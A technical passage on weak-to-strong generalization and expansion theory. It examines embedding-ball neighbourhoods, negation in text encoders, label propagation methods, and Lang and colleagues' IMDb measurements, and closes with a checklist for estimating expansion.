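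The guarantee allows for a neighbour in the worst possible direction, but most neighbours lie in other directions. In an embedding with 768 dimensions, a step of 0.447 in a random direction changes the score by only about 0.08 (2.24 divided by √768). Average-case robustness can therefore hold with much smaller margins. Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, and w may well align with one of the high-variance directions, so the typical change is probably larger than 0.08.

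### How pretraining brings distant examples together

Contrastive pretraining gives similar embeddings to augmentations of the same image, but it can also do so for images that share no augmentation. HaoChen and colleagues illustrate this with images of two very different French bulldogs, connected by a sequence of images of other French bulldogs in which each looks much like the next. The intermediate images need not be in the training set, as long as the population contains them.

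They also describe the idea as a random walk that starts at one augmented example, moves to a second augmentation of the same original, and repeats from there. Their assumptions roughly mean that after some number of steps, the walk is still likely to be in the same class, but its position no longer depends on where in the class it started. This requires very few links between classes. With two equally large classes, the first and last examples of a 100-step walk share a label 91% of the time if the chance of crossing at each step is 0.1%, but only 57% of the time if it is 1%.

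Distances in an embedding trained with the spectral contrastive loss reflect such chains. In the ideal case, two classes have no links between them and the embedding has two dimensions. The embedding that minimises the loss then gives every member of a class the same vector, no matter how many steps apart they are. Even a tiny ball around one bulldog therefore contains the other, whereas an augmentation neighbourhood contains only the nearest dogs in the chain.

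Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and the spare ones can encode an example's position along the chain, which moves the ends apart again. Saunshi and colleagues argue that augmentations of different images hardly overlap. If so, there may be few chains, and similar embeddings would have to come from the network's architecture. An embedding ball may still contain both bulldogs in that case, but the theory of the augmentation graph does not guarantee it.

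### Does the embedding already contain the answer?

If nearby examples nearly always share a label, the embedding may seem to have solved the task before the teacher supplies any labels, and in the ideal case above it almost has. Each class is a single point, so every student gives all the examples in a class the same label, and the embedding ball is as uninformative as the neighbourhood that contains the whole class.

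The clusters still need labels. HaoChen and colleagues show that the number of true labels needed grows only linearly with the embedding's dimension, which has to grow with the number of clusters. Weak labels may also be enough. If a teacher were right 70% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote over 25 labels would mislabel a cluster only 1.7% of the time. But real teachers' errors are not independent, and a teacher may mislabel every point in a cluster.

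Nearby examples can share labels without forming clusters. Suppose the embeddings are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.01, and the true label is positive above 0.6. Only examples between 0.59 and 0.61 have neighbours of the other class, so separation holds for 98% of the data. It would also hold for 98% if the true boundary were at 0.3. The embedding therefore doesn't determine where the boundary is, and that information has to come from the teacher's labels.

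Whether weak labels can do this depends on where the errors are. Suppose the embedding and radius are fixed, the teacher mislabels 20% of the positive examples, and the student can only choose a cut-off. If the errors are spread evenly, moving the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.7 matches the errors in between but contradicts four times as many correct labels. The best cut-off is still 0.6, and the expansion factor c is about 1. If the errors instead fill the stretch from 0.6 to 0.68, a student with its cut-off at 0.68 agrees with the teacher everywhere. Together, these errors have only 3% of the good points as neighbours, so c is at most 0.03, below the 0.25 that the counting argument requires.

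Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that an embedding can be useful without already solving the task. On Spouse, a linear layer trained on the embeddings with true labels reached an F1 score of only 15.7. Hand-written rules scored 47.0 alone and 52.2 when combined with the embeddings. On the sentiment of tweets about the weather, the combination reached 98.0% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for the rules alone and 90.0% for a linear layer trained on a small set of true labels. Weak labels were nearly enough there, although the researchers used the small labelled set to choose the radii.

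The objection still partly holds. An expansion theorem that uses embedding balls as neighbourhoods explains why a student corrects its teacher if the embedding is suitable, but it doesn't explain why pretraining produced such an embedding, which may be most of what needs explaining. Checking that nearby examples share a label also requires true labels, which the weak teacher's labels were supposed to replace.

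### The student's own embedding or another model's

If the neighbourhood is defined by distance in the student's own embedding φ, the margin bound applies directly. But the neighbourhood then misses the same distinctions as the student. If φ places two opposite statements close together, the ball around one contains the other, and a robust probe gives both the same label.

Another model's embedding, ψ, can provide more independent evidence that neighbours belong together, but robustness no longer follows automatically. The bound carries over only if the student's embedding does not stretch distances too much:

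‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖ψ(x) − ψ(x′)‖

The margin needed is then L‖w‖r. No finite L exists if ψ gives two texts the same vector and φ does not, for example because ψ ignores word order. One then has to measure how often the student gives neighbours the same label.

An embedding on which the *teacher* is smooth is a poor choice. Suppose the teacher is a linear probe on φ with weights v. By the same bound, any example with a margin above ‖v‖r has the same pseudolabel as all its neighbours. If that pseudolabel is wrong, it is also wrong for every neighbour in the same class, so the example has no good neighbours. Only errors near the teacher's boundary can have good neighbours. A keyword rule can avoid this problem because its label can change between two reviews that SentenceBERT places close together.

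### Opposites that lie close together

Text encoders learn what words mean from the contexts they occur in. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes their insensitivity to negation and antonyms to this way of learning. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) notes that "hot" and "cold" can look as similar as real synonyms because people use them in the same contexts.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" and a version that begins "Administer". *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) found that, in the sentence encoder SONAR, two long sentences that differed only by the words "very well" had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. In each of these pairs, a ball with a minimum cosine of 0.9 around one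 sentence contains the other.

Word overlap appears to be the main reason embeddings place a reversed instruction closer to the original than a paraphrase. In Frias's test sentences, reversed instructions shared about 72% of their words with the original, while complete rewordings with the same meaning shared 6%. The reversal moved the embedding less than the rewording in all 180 comparisons. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. With the two best encoders, a random paraphrase was closer to the original than a random reversal 79% to 90% of the time. The test had only ten pairs per group, but it suggests that embeddings encode reversals, though less strongly than wording.

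Adjusting the radius does not solve this. The best cosine cut-off differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs with high and low word overlap. A radius small enough to exclude reversals therefore also excludes many faithful rewordings, which are the most important links in a text neighbourhood.

A linear probe may still be able to distinguish texts with opposite meanings that fall in the same ball. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in the text encoder of a vision-language model, adding "not" moves the embedding by 31% of its length, in a similar direction for different concepts. For unit vectors, this is a step of 0.31, well inside a ball of radius 0.447. A probe with enough weight in that direction can tell "X" from "not X", but only where its margin is too small for the robustness guarantee. A probe that is robust on the whole ball gives both the same label, so it gets one of them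 wrong.

The choice of encoder makes a large difference. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares how much negation and slight noise each lower a sentence's similarity to the original. The two distributions of similarities overlapped by only 2% in one good case, but by 98% with a SentenceBERT model built on MPNet, the type that Lang and colleagues used. With FastText, an older method based on word vectors, the overlap was 67%, and negated sentences stayed closer to the original than noisy ones. These figures do not all come from the same texts, so they do not give an exact ranking.

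*Computation Over Geometry* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion using PAWS-X, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. It finds that models can detect whether two sentences mean the same thing when they process both together, but that frozen embeddings computed separately do not contain this information. An embedding ball compares separately computed vectors, so changing its radius would not help on such pairs.

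How much this matters depends on the task. An instruction to withhold a drug and one to administer it have the same topic label, so placing them close together does no harm in topic classification. The problem is more serious for sentiment with the keyword teacher. A complaint about "an incredible waste of time" shares its keyword, and perhaps much else, with reviews that praise "an incredible film". If the embedding mostly follows wording, the correctly labelled reviews nearest to the complaint belong to the other class and do not help correct the teacher's error.

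For images, the corresponding risk is that embeddings are close because the images share a background or style. Contrastive pretraining with random crops brings together two crops of the same photograph, even when one shows a hedgehog and the other only grass. Over many photographs, this could place hedgehogs near other animals that people photograph on grass. Style can also matter more than the object. On DomainNet, the classifiers that Shen and colleagues trained from scratch confused different classes in the same style more often than the same class in different styles, while with CLIP the order was reversed. These are classification errors, not distances, but they suggest that a CLIP neighbourhood is less likely to group images by style. Background can also be informative, since a court is good evidence that a video shows basketball.

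### Copying labels to nearby examples

Chen and colleagues' method, Liger, uses embedding neighbours to fill in labels where the teacher abstains. The teacher consists of several weak sources, such as a rule that a YouTube comment is spam if it contains "check out". When a source abstains on an example, Liger finds the nearest example on which that source voted, and copies the vote if the two examples lie within a radius set for that source. Liger also divides the embedding space into regions and estimates each source's reliability separately in each.

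A larger radius provides more votes but less accurate ones. Define a source's score as how often it is right minus how often it is wrong when it votes, and call this score a. Let M(r) be an upper bound on the chance that an example the source votes on lies within r of an example of another class on which it abstains. Chen and colleagues show that the copied votes score at least a − (1 + β)M(r), where β is the source's score near such changes of label. A source that is right 90% of the time has a = 0.8. Since β is at most 1, its copied votes are right at least 80% of the time if M(r) is 0.1, and at least 60% of the time if M(r) is 0.3.

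They tested the method on six tasks. The scores are accuracy for the first two and F1 for the others. The last column gives the increase in the share of examples that receive votes.

| Task | Sources alone | With copied votes | Full method | Increase in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam comments | 83.6 | 94.0 | 95.0 | 45.5 points |
| Weather tweets | 78.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 90.2 points |
| Spouse | 47.0 | 50.0 | 52.2 | 12.1 points |
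| Basketball | 27.9 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 8.3 points |
| TV commercials | 88.4 | 92.3 | 93.5 | 18.8 points |
| Tennis rallies | 82.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 32.5 points |

Copying votes raised the score by 13.1 points on average, or 7.3 without Basketball. Coverage alone does not explain the gains, because Tennis gained four times as much coverage as Basketball but hardly any accuracy.

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2022), in *Label Propagation with Weak Supervision*, spread labels through a whole graph. They link examples by the Euclidean distance between their BERT or ResNet embeddings and choose the average number of links per example as a setting. Every link has the same weight. Each example then gets a score f between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise

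½ [Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)² + m Σᵢ(fᵢ − hᵢ)²],

where wᵢⱼ is 1 for linked examples and 0 otherwise, h is the weak label, and m sets how much it counts. The scores of 100 examples with true labels stay fixed. Suppose an example has the weak label 0 but four neighbours with a fixed score of 1. With m = 1, its score becomes 8/9, so its neighbours overrule the weak label. If three of the four neighbours have a score of 0 instead, it becomes 2/9 and the weak label stands.

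Their error bound combines the same two sources of information, the graph and the weak labels, and groups examples by their number of steps from the nearest true label. Suppose ten examples are one step away. They have 30 links back to true labels and three links to examples of another class, and their weak labels are wrong 20% of the time. With m = 1, the bound's main term for this group is (3 + 10 × 0.2)/(30 + 10), or 12.5%. Using only the graph would give 10%, and using only the weak labels would give 20%. The terms add up with each step and can grow exponentially where more links lead away from the true labels than back towards them.

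Without weak labels, propagation from 100 true labels reached only 12.0% of a set of YouTube comments, 9.4% of a set of text messages, and 1.6% of CDR, a biomedical dataset. The graphs were too disconnected, but gaps in a dataset do not show that expansion fails in the population.

Adding the weak labels raised coverage to about 90% of the YouTube comments and 92% of CDR, but only to about 49% of the text messages. The graph substantially improved the accuracy of the weak labels only on the YouTube comments, where the best variant raised it from 76.0% to 89.5%, counting abstentions as half right. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0% on the text messages and from 70.6% to 72.9% on CDR. Compared with combining the rules without a graph, the best variant improved the final classifier by 2.9 points on the YouTube comments and by about one point or less on the other three tasks.

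Pukdee and colleagues also ran Liger. On CDR its labels were 50.6% accurate, which is close to chance for two classes. The embedding may partly explain this, but Liger also combined the rules differently, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

### Overlap density: which examples connect easy and hard ones

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) uses closeness to find the examples that let a student go beyond its teacher. It distinguishes *easy patterns*, which both models can use, from *hard patterns*, which only the student can. For the keyword teacher, "incredible" is an easy pattern, while "I forgot I was in a cinema" is a hard one. A review that contains both is an overlap point. The teacher labels it correctly because of the keyword, and the student can learn from it that the other phrase is also praise. The student can then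 classify reviews that contain only the hard pattern.

In terms of expansion, the overlap points are the good neighbours of the hard-only points that the teacher gets wrong. The theorem of Shin and colleagues builds on that of Lang and colleagues and, like it, does not specify the neighbourhood, but their method for finding overlap points needs a measure of closeness. The method treats the examples on which the teacher is least confident as hard-only. It scores each remaining example by its largest absolute cosine similarity to any hard-only example, and counts those with high scores as overlap points. An algorithm sets the confidence and similarity thresholds by detecting sudden changes in the sorted values. For neural networks, the vectors come from the last layer, which gave clearer results than the raw inputs.

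This score ignores the sign, so it does not define a neighbourhood in the sense of the expansion theorems. Shin and colleagues model the two classes as mirror images. A positive overlap point has the average vector (e, h), where e is the easy pattern and h the hard one, and a negative hard-only point has (0, −h). Their inner product is −‖h‖², so they count as close despite their opposite labels. A positive easy-only point, (e, 0), has an inner product of zero with both kinds of hard-only point. The score therefore detects whether two points share a type of pattern, as the method requires, but using it to define N(x) would break separation.

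Shin and colleagues tested the idea on 19 language datasets, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and a linear probe on Llama 3 8B as the student. They varied the share of overlap points in the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the amount of data fixed. The student's accuracy generally rose with this share. On some datasets it approached the accuracy of a student trained on true labels, while on others it stayed near or below the teacher's. The pattern was similar on nine datasets that used hand-written rules as the teacher.

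The method found about 3,850 overlap points among 5,000 Amazon reviews but only about 660 among 5,000 pairs from PAWS, the English dataset behind PAWS-X. The low PAWS count fits the finding that embedding the two sentences separately misses what matters in such pairs, although the PAWS experiment gave the model both sentences together as one example.

A higher share of overlap points may also help simply because the examples they replace include those on which the teacher was least confident, so the remaining labels are probably more accurate. In synthetic data, adding overlap points improved the student on hard-only points, but adding easy-only points, which have reliable labels, did not. Running the same comparison on the language datasets would show how much of the gain there comes from more accurate labels.

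Overlap points found by closeness in one model's embedding also seem to help train a very different student, at least on the datasets with hand-written rules. Shin and colleagues used a small neural network to find these points, then trained XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, on the selected data. Accuracy again tended to rise with the share of overlap points. The margin bound cannot explain this result, because XGBoost does not use the network's embedding.

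## Measuring whether a chosen neighbourhood expands

The same paraphrases or embedding balls may expand for one teacher and student but not for another, so one has to measure expansion for each combination of neighbourhood, teacher and student. Lang and colleagues give a procedure for this, but it needs true labels, so it suits tasks with known answers.

### From two sets to one number

Let B be the set whose subsets have to expand, and A the set in which we count their neighbours. Both belong to the same true class. The procedure has six steps:

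1. Choose A and B. For *good-to-bad* expansion, B contains the good points and A the bad points. For *bad-to-good* expansion, which the earlier counting argument used, the roles are reversed.
2. Build a neighbourhood oracle, a procedure that takes an example x from A and returns a neighbour n(x) in B.
3. Train the student several times on the teacher's labels, each time on a different random part of the training data.
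4. For each trained student, find its set U in B. For good-to-bad expansion, U is the student's *non-mistake set*, the good points that it labels correctly. For bad-to-good expansion, U is its mistake set, the bad points that it labels wrongly. In both cases, the theory excludes points where the student is not robust.
5. Compute ĉ(U), the share of examples in A whose neighbour n(x) is in U, divided by the share of examples in B that are in U.
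6. Keep the smallest ĉ, ignoring any U that makes up less than a share q of B.

This example measures good-to-bad expansion in the class of 100, which has 20 bad points and 80 good ones. One student labels 72 of the good points correctly, or 90%. The oracle supplies a good neighbour for each of the 20 bad points, and the student labels nine of these neighbours correctly, or 45%. This gives ĉ = 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. A second student labels 95% of the good points and 40% of the neighbours correctly, which gives 0.4/0.95 ≈ 0.42. The estimate is the smaller of the two ratios, 0.42.

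The denominator is easy to estimate from any labelled sample. The numerator is harder. As with training images, a dataset will hardly ever contain two reviews that are neighbours, so counting pairs in it would give an expansion of zero even if the population expands well. The oracle avoids this by producing a neighbour instead of searching for one. If n(x) is in U, then x has a neighbour in U and therefore belongs to N(U), so

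P(N(U) | A) ≥ P(n(x) ∈ U | A).

This holds however the oracle picks its neighbour, provided that n(x) really is a neighbour of x and could occur in B.

### What the finite-sample theorem guarantees

Expansion can look better in a sample than it is in the population. Lang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, ĉ(U) exceeds its population value by at most a margin that depends on the VC dimension d of the family of relevant sets, and that this holds for all those sets at once. Here d is the largest number of points that the family can divide in every possible way. Only sets that some student can produce have to expand. If every subset of B had to, d would be as large as B and the theorem would be useless. With two labels, the VC dimension of the students' mistake sets is no larger than that of the student's model class.

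With n_A and n_B sampled examples, m = n_A + n_B, and a smallest permitted share q̄ for any U, the margin at confidence 1 − δ is

(4(4 + √γ)/√γ) · √[(d log(2em/d) + log(8/δ)) / (n_A q̄²)], where γ = n_B q̄/n_A.

(The printed theorem lacks the √γ in the denominator, but the last step of its proof requires it.)

A linear probe on 768-dimensional embeddings has d = 769. With q̄ = 0.5 and equal sample sizes, a margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence would require about four billion examples from each set. The theorem shows that expansion can be checked from finite data in principle, but it doesn't give usable error bars for an ordinary experiment.

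Finding the worst set is hard even with enough data. Checking every subset exactly is coNP-complete, so probably no efficient algorithm exists. Searching only the sets that a student class can produce is also intractable in general. As a shortcut, retraining the student on random subsamples tests a few of these sets.

### The IMDb study: teacher, student and oracle

Lang and colleagues applied the procedure to IMDb film reviews, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing, half of them positive. The teacher is the keyword rule from the running example, which labels each review by whichever of "incredible" and "horrible" occurs more often and abstains if neither does. It covers only 6% of reviews, and it is wrong on 10.5% of the covered negative reviews and 32.9% of the covered positive ones. The test set therefore contains only 100 to 200 bad points per class.

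The student was a linear probe on SentenceBERT embeddings. Lang and colleagues trained it five times, each time on a random 80% of the covered training reviews. They decided when to stop by measuring its agreement with the teacher on the other 20%, so no true labels influenced the training. They did not tune the learning rate or weight decay.

The oracle had to turn a wrongly labelled review into a correctly labelled paraphrase. In their example, a negative review ends "Watching it was an incredible burden", and the teacher calls it positive. The oracle rewrites it in two steps:

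- A paraphrase model rewords the review with both keywords blocked, which gives "Watching it was a burden". The teacher abstains on this version.
- GPT-4 then rewrites a sentence so that it includes the correct keyword, which gives "Watching it was a horrible burden". The teacher calls this version negative, so it is a good neighbour.

Attempts that didn't meet the constraint were resampled. Exchanging the keywords produces a bad point from a good one, and stopping after the first step of the exchange gives a neighbour on which the teacher abstains.

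After each step, the filter trained on true labels checked that the review still belonged to its class. This filter appears to be a linear probe on the same SentenceBERT embeddings, so it may miss label changes that the embeddings do not capture. It also rejects valid paraphrases that are hard for such a probe to classify, so the remaining ones are probably easier for the student than typical paraphrases.

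### Results on the covered reviews

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Good-to-bad expansion | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Teacher's error | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Student's disagreement with the teacher | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on the student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The bound follows from another count in the class of 100. The student disagrees with the teacher on the errors it corrects and on the good points it gets wrong. Its own mistakes are the errors it keeps and those same good points. With two labels, therefore,

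mistakes = disagreements + 20 − 2 × (errors corrected).

Good-to-bad expansion guarantees that the student corrects a minimum share of the teacher's errors. If a robust student labels a share g of the good points correctly, at least a share c · g of the bad points have one of these good points as a neighbour, and the student must label those bad points correctly too. A student that disagrees with the teacher on few enough points must label at least three quarters of the good points correctly, so it corrects at least a share 0.75c of the errors.

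Let α be the teacher's error rate, D the student's rate of disagreement with the teacher, and ρ the share of points where the student is not robust. The correction bound of Lang and colleagues is then

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c) + ρ · 2α/(1 − 2α).

The theorem applies if the points where the student disagrees with the teacher or lacks robustness make up at most a fraction (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of all points. It also limits q.

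With ρ = 0, the bound for negative reviews is 0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.27) = 0.09. For positive reviews it is 0.29 + 0.33 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.37. The table shows 0.05 for negative reviews because Lang and colleagues computed it from a tighter version that doesn't round the share of correct good points down to three quarters:

(D − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αρ) / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c/(1 − α + cα).

Here c′ is 0.86 for negative reviews, and the result is 0.04/0.81, or 0.05. For positive reviews both versions give 0.37.

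The theory therefore predicts that the student will improve on the teacher for negative reviews and makes no such prediction for positive ones, which matches the outcome. This match is encouraging, but it covers only two cases.

The result for positive reviews is also less clear than the table suggests, because Lang and colleagues report only the worst of five runs in it. On average, the student was right on 69.1% of covered positive reviews and the teacher on 67.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points between runs. For negative reviews, the student's average error was 4.5%, slightly higher than the supposed worst case of 4%. Given the reported spread of 1.4 points, at least one run must have had an error of about 5% or more, and the computed bound is also about 5%.

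The equation for mistakes also gives rough estimates of how the student's labels differed from the teacher's. On negative reviews, the student seems to have corrected about 86% of the teacher's errors and mislabelled only about 3% of the points the teacher got right. On positive reviews, it seems to have corrected about 41% of the errors and mislabelled about 23% of the points the teacher got right. The estimates are rough because the figures in the table may come from different runs.

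### The same neighbourhood in the other direction

Lang and colleagues also restate Wei and colleagues' theorem in terms of bad-to-good expansion. The restated theorem requires c to exceed α/(1−α), the threshold from the counting argument.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Good-to-bad expansion (must exceed 0) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Bad-to-good expansion | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Threshold for bad-to-good expansion | 0.12 | 0.49 |

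For positive reviews, the same paraphrases meet the condition of the first theorem but not of the other. The first theorem applies whenever c is above zero, but its bound here is 0.37, which is higher than the teacher's error of 0.33, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement. With the student's disagreement at 0.29, c would have to exceed about 0.56 to bring the bound below the teacher's error.

The two directions give such different numbers because they measure different behaviour. Good-to-bad expansion is high when the student is right on the good paraphrases of bad reviews. Bad-to-good expansion is high when the student makes mistakes on bad reviews and also makes many on the bad paraphrases of good reviews. If the student keeps 14% of the teacher's errors on negative reviews, an expansion of 0.17 means it gets only about 2.4% of those paraphrases wrong. The filter probably lowers this figure,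 because it removes paraphrases that a linear probe would misclassify. An oracle that searched for difficult paraphrases might find more bad-to-good expansion in the same neighbourhood.

### The 94% of reviews without a pseudolabel

The bound uses two expansion factors for uncovered reviews, which are those on which the teacher abstains. The first, c₁, compares the uncovered reviews that the student gets wrong with their neighbours among the good points. The second, c₂, compares the uncovered reviews that the student gets right with their neighbours among the bad points.

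| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| c₁, expansion to good points | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| c₂, expansion to bad points | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Bound on the student's error | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Student's error (worst run) | 0.16 | 0.29 |

If we ignore robustness and very small sets, the bound is

(D − c₂α) / (c₁ − (c₁ + c₂)α).

Expansion to the bad points helps because it accounts for some of the student's disagreement with the teacher. If a robust student is right on an uncovered review, it is also right on that review's bad neighbours and must disagree with the teacher there. These disagreements are corrections, so the bound subtracts them before counting the rest as mistakes. A simpler bound that uses only c₁ is D/(c₁(1−α)), or about 0.84 for negative reviews and 0.58 for positive ones. Both are worse than the 0.5 error of guessing, while the bounds in the table are better.

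c₁ is low for negative reviews because the student rarely errs on a "horrible" review after the oracle removes the word, even though it gets up to 16% of ordinary uncovered negative reviews wrong. Reviews that use the word probably contain other clear signs that they are negative, so the rule selects easy examples, and their neighbours give little information about harder ones.

### Bag-of-words against SentenceBERT

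Lang and colleagues trained a bag-of-words student on the same pseudolabels. The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs for the SentenceBERT student trained on pseudolabels.

| | Teacher | Bag-of-words | SentenceBERT probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews, trained on true labels | – | 84.9 | 89.4 |
| All reviews, trained on pseudolabels | – | 50.1 | 81.8 |
| Covered negative | 89.5 | 89.5 | 95.5 |
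| Covered positive | 67.1 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Uncovered negative | abstains | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Uncovered positive | abstains | 0.0 | 74.9 |

The bag-of-words student exactly matches the teacher's accuracy on covered reviews and classifies every uncovered review as negative. It reaches 84.9% when trained on true labels, so it can do much better, but the pseudolabels provide no training signal for doing so.

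In the published version of their paper, Lang and colleagues prove that the good-to-bad condition fails whenever the student class contains an exact copy of the teacher. The copy is right on every good point. If a good point has a bad neighbour with the same true label, the copy labels the two differently, so it is not robust there and the theory excludes the point. The remaining good points have no bad neighbours, so c is zero.

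This result depends on excluding non-robust points. Without the exclusion, the procedure gives the bag-of-words student a perfect expansion estimate of ĉ = 1, higher than SentenceBERT's, even though the student has learned only two keywords. The student is right on every good point and on every good paraphrase of a bad point, since each contains the correct keyword. With D = 0 and ρ = 0, the tighter bound for negative reviews is then −0.14, which is impossible for an error rate.

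### Which way the shortcuts err

The oracle makes the estimate too *low* because it returns only one neighbour for each example in A, and that neighbour may be outside U even though another is inside. In the class of 100, suppose 15 of the 20 bad points have a good neighbour that the student gets right, but the oracle finds such a neighbour for only nine. The numerator is then 0.45 instead of 0.75. As long as the oracle returns genuine neighbours, a high ĉ is therefore more informative than a low one, which may reflect a poor oracle.

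Using only five retrainings makes the estimate too high, because the smallest of five values cannot be below the smallest of all possible values. If one retraining in ten produces a set with much worse expansion, five independent runs miss it 59% of the time. The study's five runs were not independent, since any two of the random subsets shared about 80% of their reviews. A 95% chance of finding a set that occurs in one run in 20 requires 59 independent runs, which is practical for a linear probe but not for a large language model.

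Leaving out the non-robust points makes the computed bound too low. Lang and colleagues set ρ to zero because their aim was to show that expansion is present. For covered negative reviews, if c stayed the same, ρ would have to reach about 26% to raise the bound from 0.05 to the teacher's 0.11. A small ρ matters much more for uncovered negative reviews, where each percentage point of non-robust reviews adds about four points to the bound and the theorem stops applying once ρ exceeds about 2%.

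It is hard to say whether the true ρ is that small. The measured c is for ordinary expansion, which requires adversarial robustness, and a review is not robust in that sense if even one of its paraphrases gets a different prediction. Average-case robustness is more realistic, but it requires robust expansion, which can't be measured with only one oracle neighbour per review.

Sampling error also affects ĉ. With about 165 wrongly labelled positive reviews, its standard error would be about 0.05, which is almost as large as the gap between the measured 0.50 and the 0.56 needed to guarantee an improvement.

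Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training*, repeated the calculation on images of cell nuclei in rat brains and kept the robustness term. The teacher was SAM, a general image-segmentation model, and the student was a network designed to separate overlapping nuclei. They described each nucleus by seven features, such as contrast, size and how much other nuclei cover it, and defined neighbours as nuclei close together in this feature space.

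Bai and colleagues measured c = 0.43 and ρ = 0.15. The teacher's error was 0.19, the student's was 0.16, and the bound was 0.32. The bound is twice the student's error and well above the teacher's, so it does not predict the improvement, though they consider it reasonably close to the observed error. The robustness term accounts for about 0.09 of the bound, which would still be about 0.24 without it. The paper names the features but gives no radius, which makes the measurement hard to repeat.

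### A checklist for augmentations and embedding balls

1. **Fix the neighbourhood first.** For augmentations, write down each operation and its range, such as crops that keep at least 40% of the image. For an embedding ball, write down the model, layer, metric and radius. Choosing these after seeing ĉ makes it easy to pick a neighbourhood that happens to look good.

2. **Check purity at several radii.** *DCoM* (2024), a paper on choosing which examples to label, uses the share of balls that contain only one class, estimated from the balls around labelled examples. This share can only fall as the radius grows. A sharp drop suggests an upper limit for the radius.

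3. **Divide each class into good, bad and uncovered points.** This takes true labels and the teacher's labels. With 100 bad points, the standard error of the numerator can be as high as 0.05, so a few hundred are preferable.

4. **Build the oracle.** For augmentations, alter a bad image at random until the teacher labels the result correctly. For an embedding ball, look for a good example within the radius in a large separate pool, or generate candidates and keep those that fall inside the ball. The search through BigGAN's images, described earlier, did something similar with pixel distance. The finite-sample theorem requires an oracle that does not depend on the test sample, so the pool must not overlap with it.

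5. **Keep the failures in the count.** If the oracle finds no neighbour for a bad point after, say, 1,000 attempts, count that point as having no neighbour in U. Dropping it would raise ĉ exactly where the neighbourhood is weakest.

6. **Have people label a random sample of pairs.** A classifier that shares the student's embeddings is a poor substitute. If 200 pairs contain no change of label, the true rate is probably below 1.5%.

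7. **Retrain the student as often as is affordable.** Vary the random seed as well as the training subset, and report the whole range of ĉ next to the minimum.

8. **Measure robustness on random neighbours.** The oracle's neighbours are a special selection, so draw others from the same neighbourhood and record how often the student's answer changes. Exclude the non-robust points from U and include ρ in the bound.

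9. **Run a control with a random oracle.** Let it return a random good point of the same class for each bad point. The expected ĉ is then about 1 for any student, because the neighbours are simply a sample of the good points. The student should be much more consistent on the real neighbourhood than on these random pairs. If it is not, the neighbourhood probably has the same fault as one that contains the whole class.

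The three ways for a neighbourhood to fail look different in these measurements:

| Failure | ĉ | Pairs labelled by people | Student's answers on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expansion | Low, or the oracle finds few neighbours | Same label | Mostly the same |
| Changed labels | May be high | Often different labels | Differ even if the student is trained on true labels |
| Non-robust student | May be high, even 1 | Same label | Often different |

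A low ĉ may be due only to a poor oracle, so a better oracle is the first thing to try. With augmentations, it helps to check how often the teacher's answer changes. If the teacher mislabels a black swan under every crop and colour shift, sampling more of them will not produce a good neighbour. With embedding balls, the bad points without good neighbours may lie together in one region, which suggests that the teacher gets a whole cluster wrong.

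When neighbours have different true labels, a student that gives them different answers can easily be mistaken for a non-robust one. Having people label the neighbours distinguishes the two cases. If a crop has removed the hedgehog and left only grass, the student is right to change its answer, and training it to be more consistent would make it worse.

The share of the teacher's errors that a student corrects can also show that the student is not robust. A robust student that gets a share g of the good points right must correct at least a share c · g of the teacher's errors. Under the estimate without exclusions, the bag-of-words student should correct all of these errors, but it corrects none. For the SentenceBERT probe on negative reviews, c · g is about 0.82 and the corrected share is about 0.86, so this check finds no sign of non-robustness. The check can still miss non-robust points,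 since a student may correct enough errors overall while giving inconsistent answers on many pairs.

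## Pretrained and randomly initialised students

If only the student changes, and the film reviews, keyword teacher and paraphrase neighbourhood stay fixed, separation stays the same but expansion and robustness can change. The bag-of-words student and the SentenceBERT probe already differed in expansion and robustness, but neither was a large network trained from scratch.

### Which mistakes a student can make

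A large enough network can fit any labels on its training examples, so it can reproduce any or all of the teacher's errors. If it can also represent the keyword rule exactly, Lang and colleagues' proof shows that good-to-bad expansion is zero. Nothing makes a randomly initialised network treat "an incredible waste of time" and "a horrible waste of time" alike. Training on the pseudolabels even encourages it to treat them differently, since the teacher labels them differently.

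A linear probe on a 768-dimensional embedding is more limited, but only on large collections of examples. It can normally divide up to 769 examples in every possible way, so with 20 bad points it could produce any mistake set. Ten thousand reviews have 2^10,000 subsets, and the probe can produce fewer than 2^4,000 of them. Expansion concerns the whole population, so the larger scale is the relevant one.

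A student can have few possible mistake sets and still be inaccurate. If an untrained network's embeddings have 768 dimensions, a probe on them has the same limit on its mistake sets as a probe on pretrained embeddings of that size, but it probably can't separate positive from negative reviews well. Pretraining matters because it makes the true division of the reviews one of those the probe can produce.

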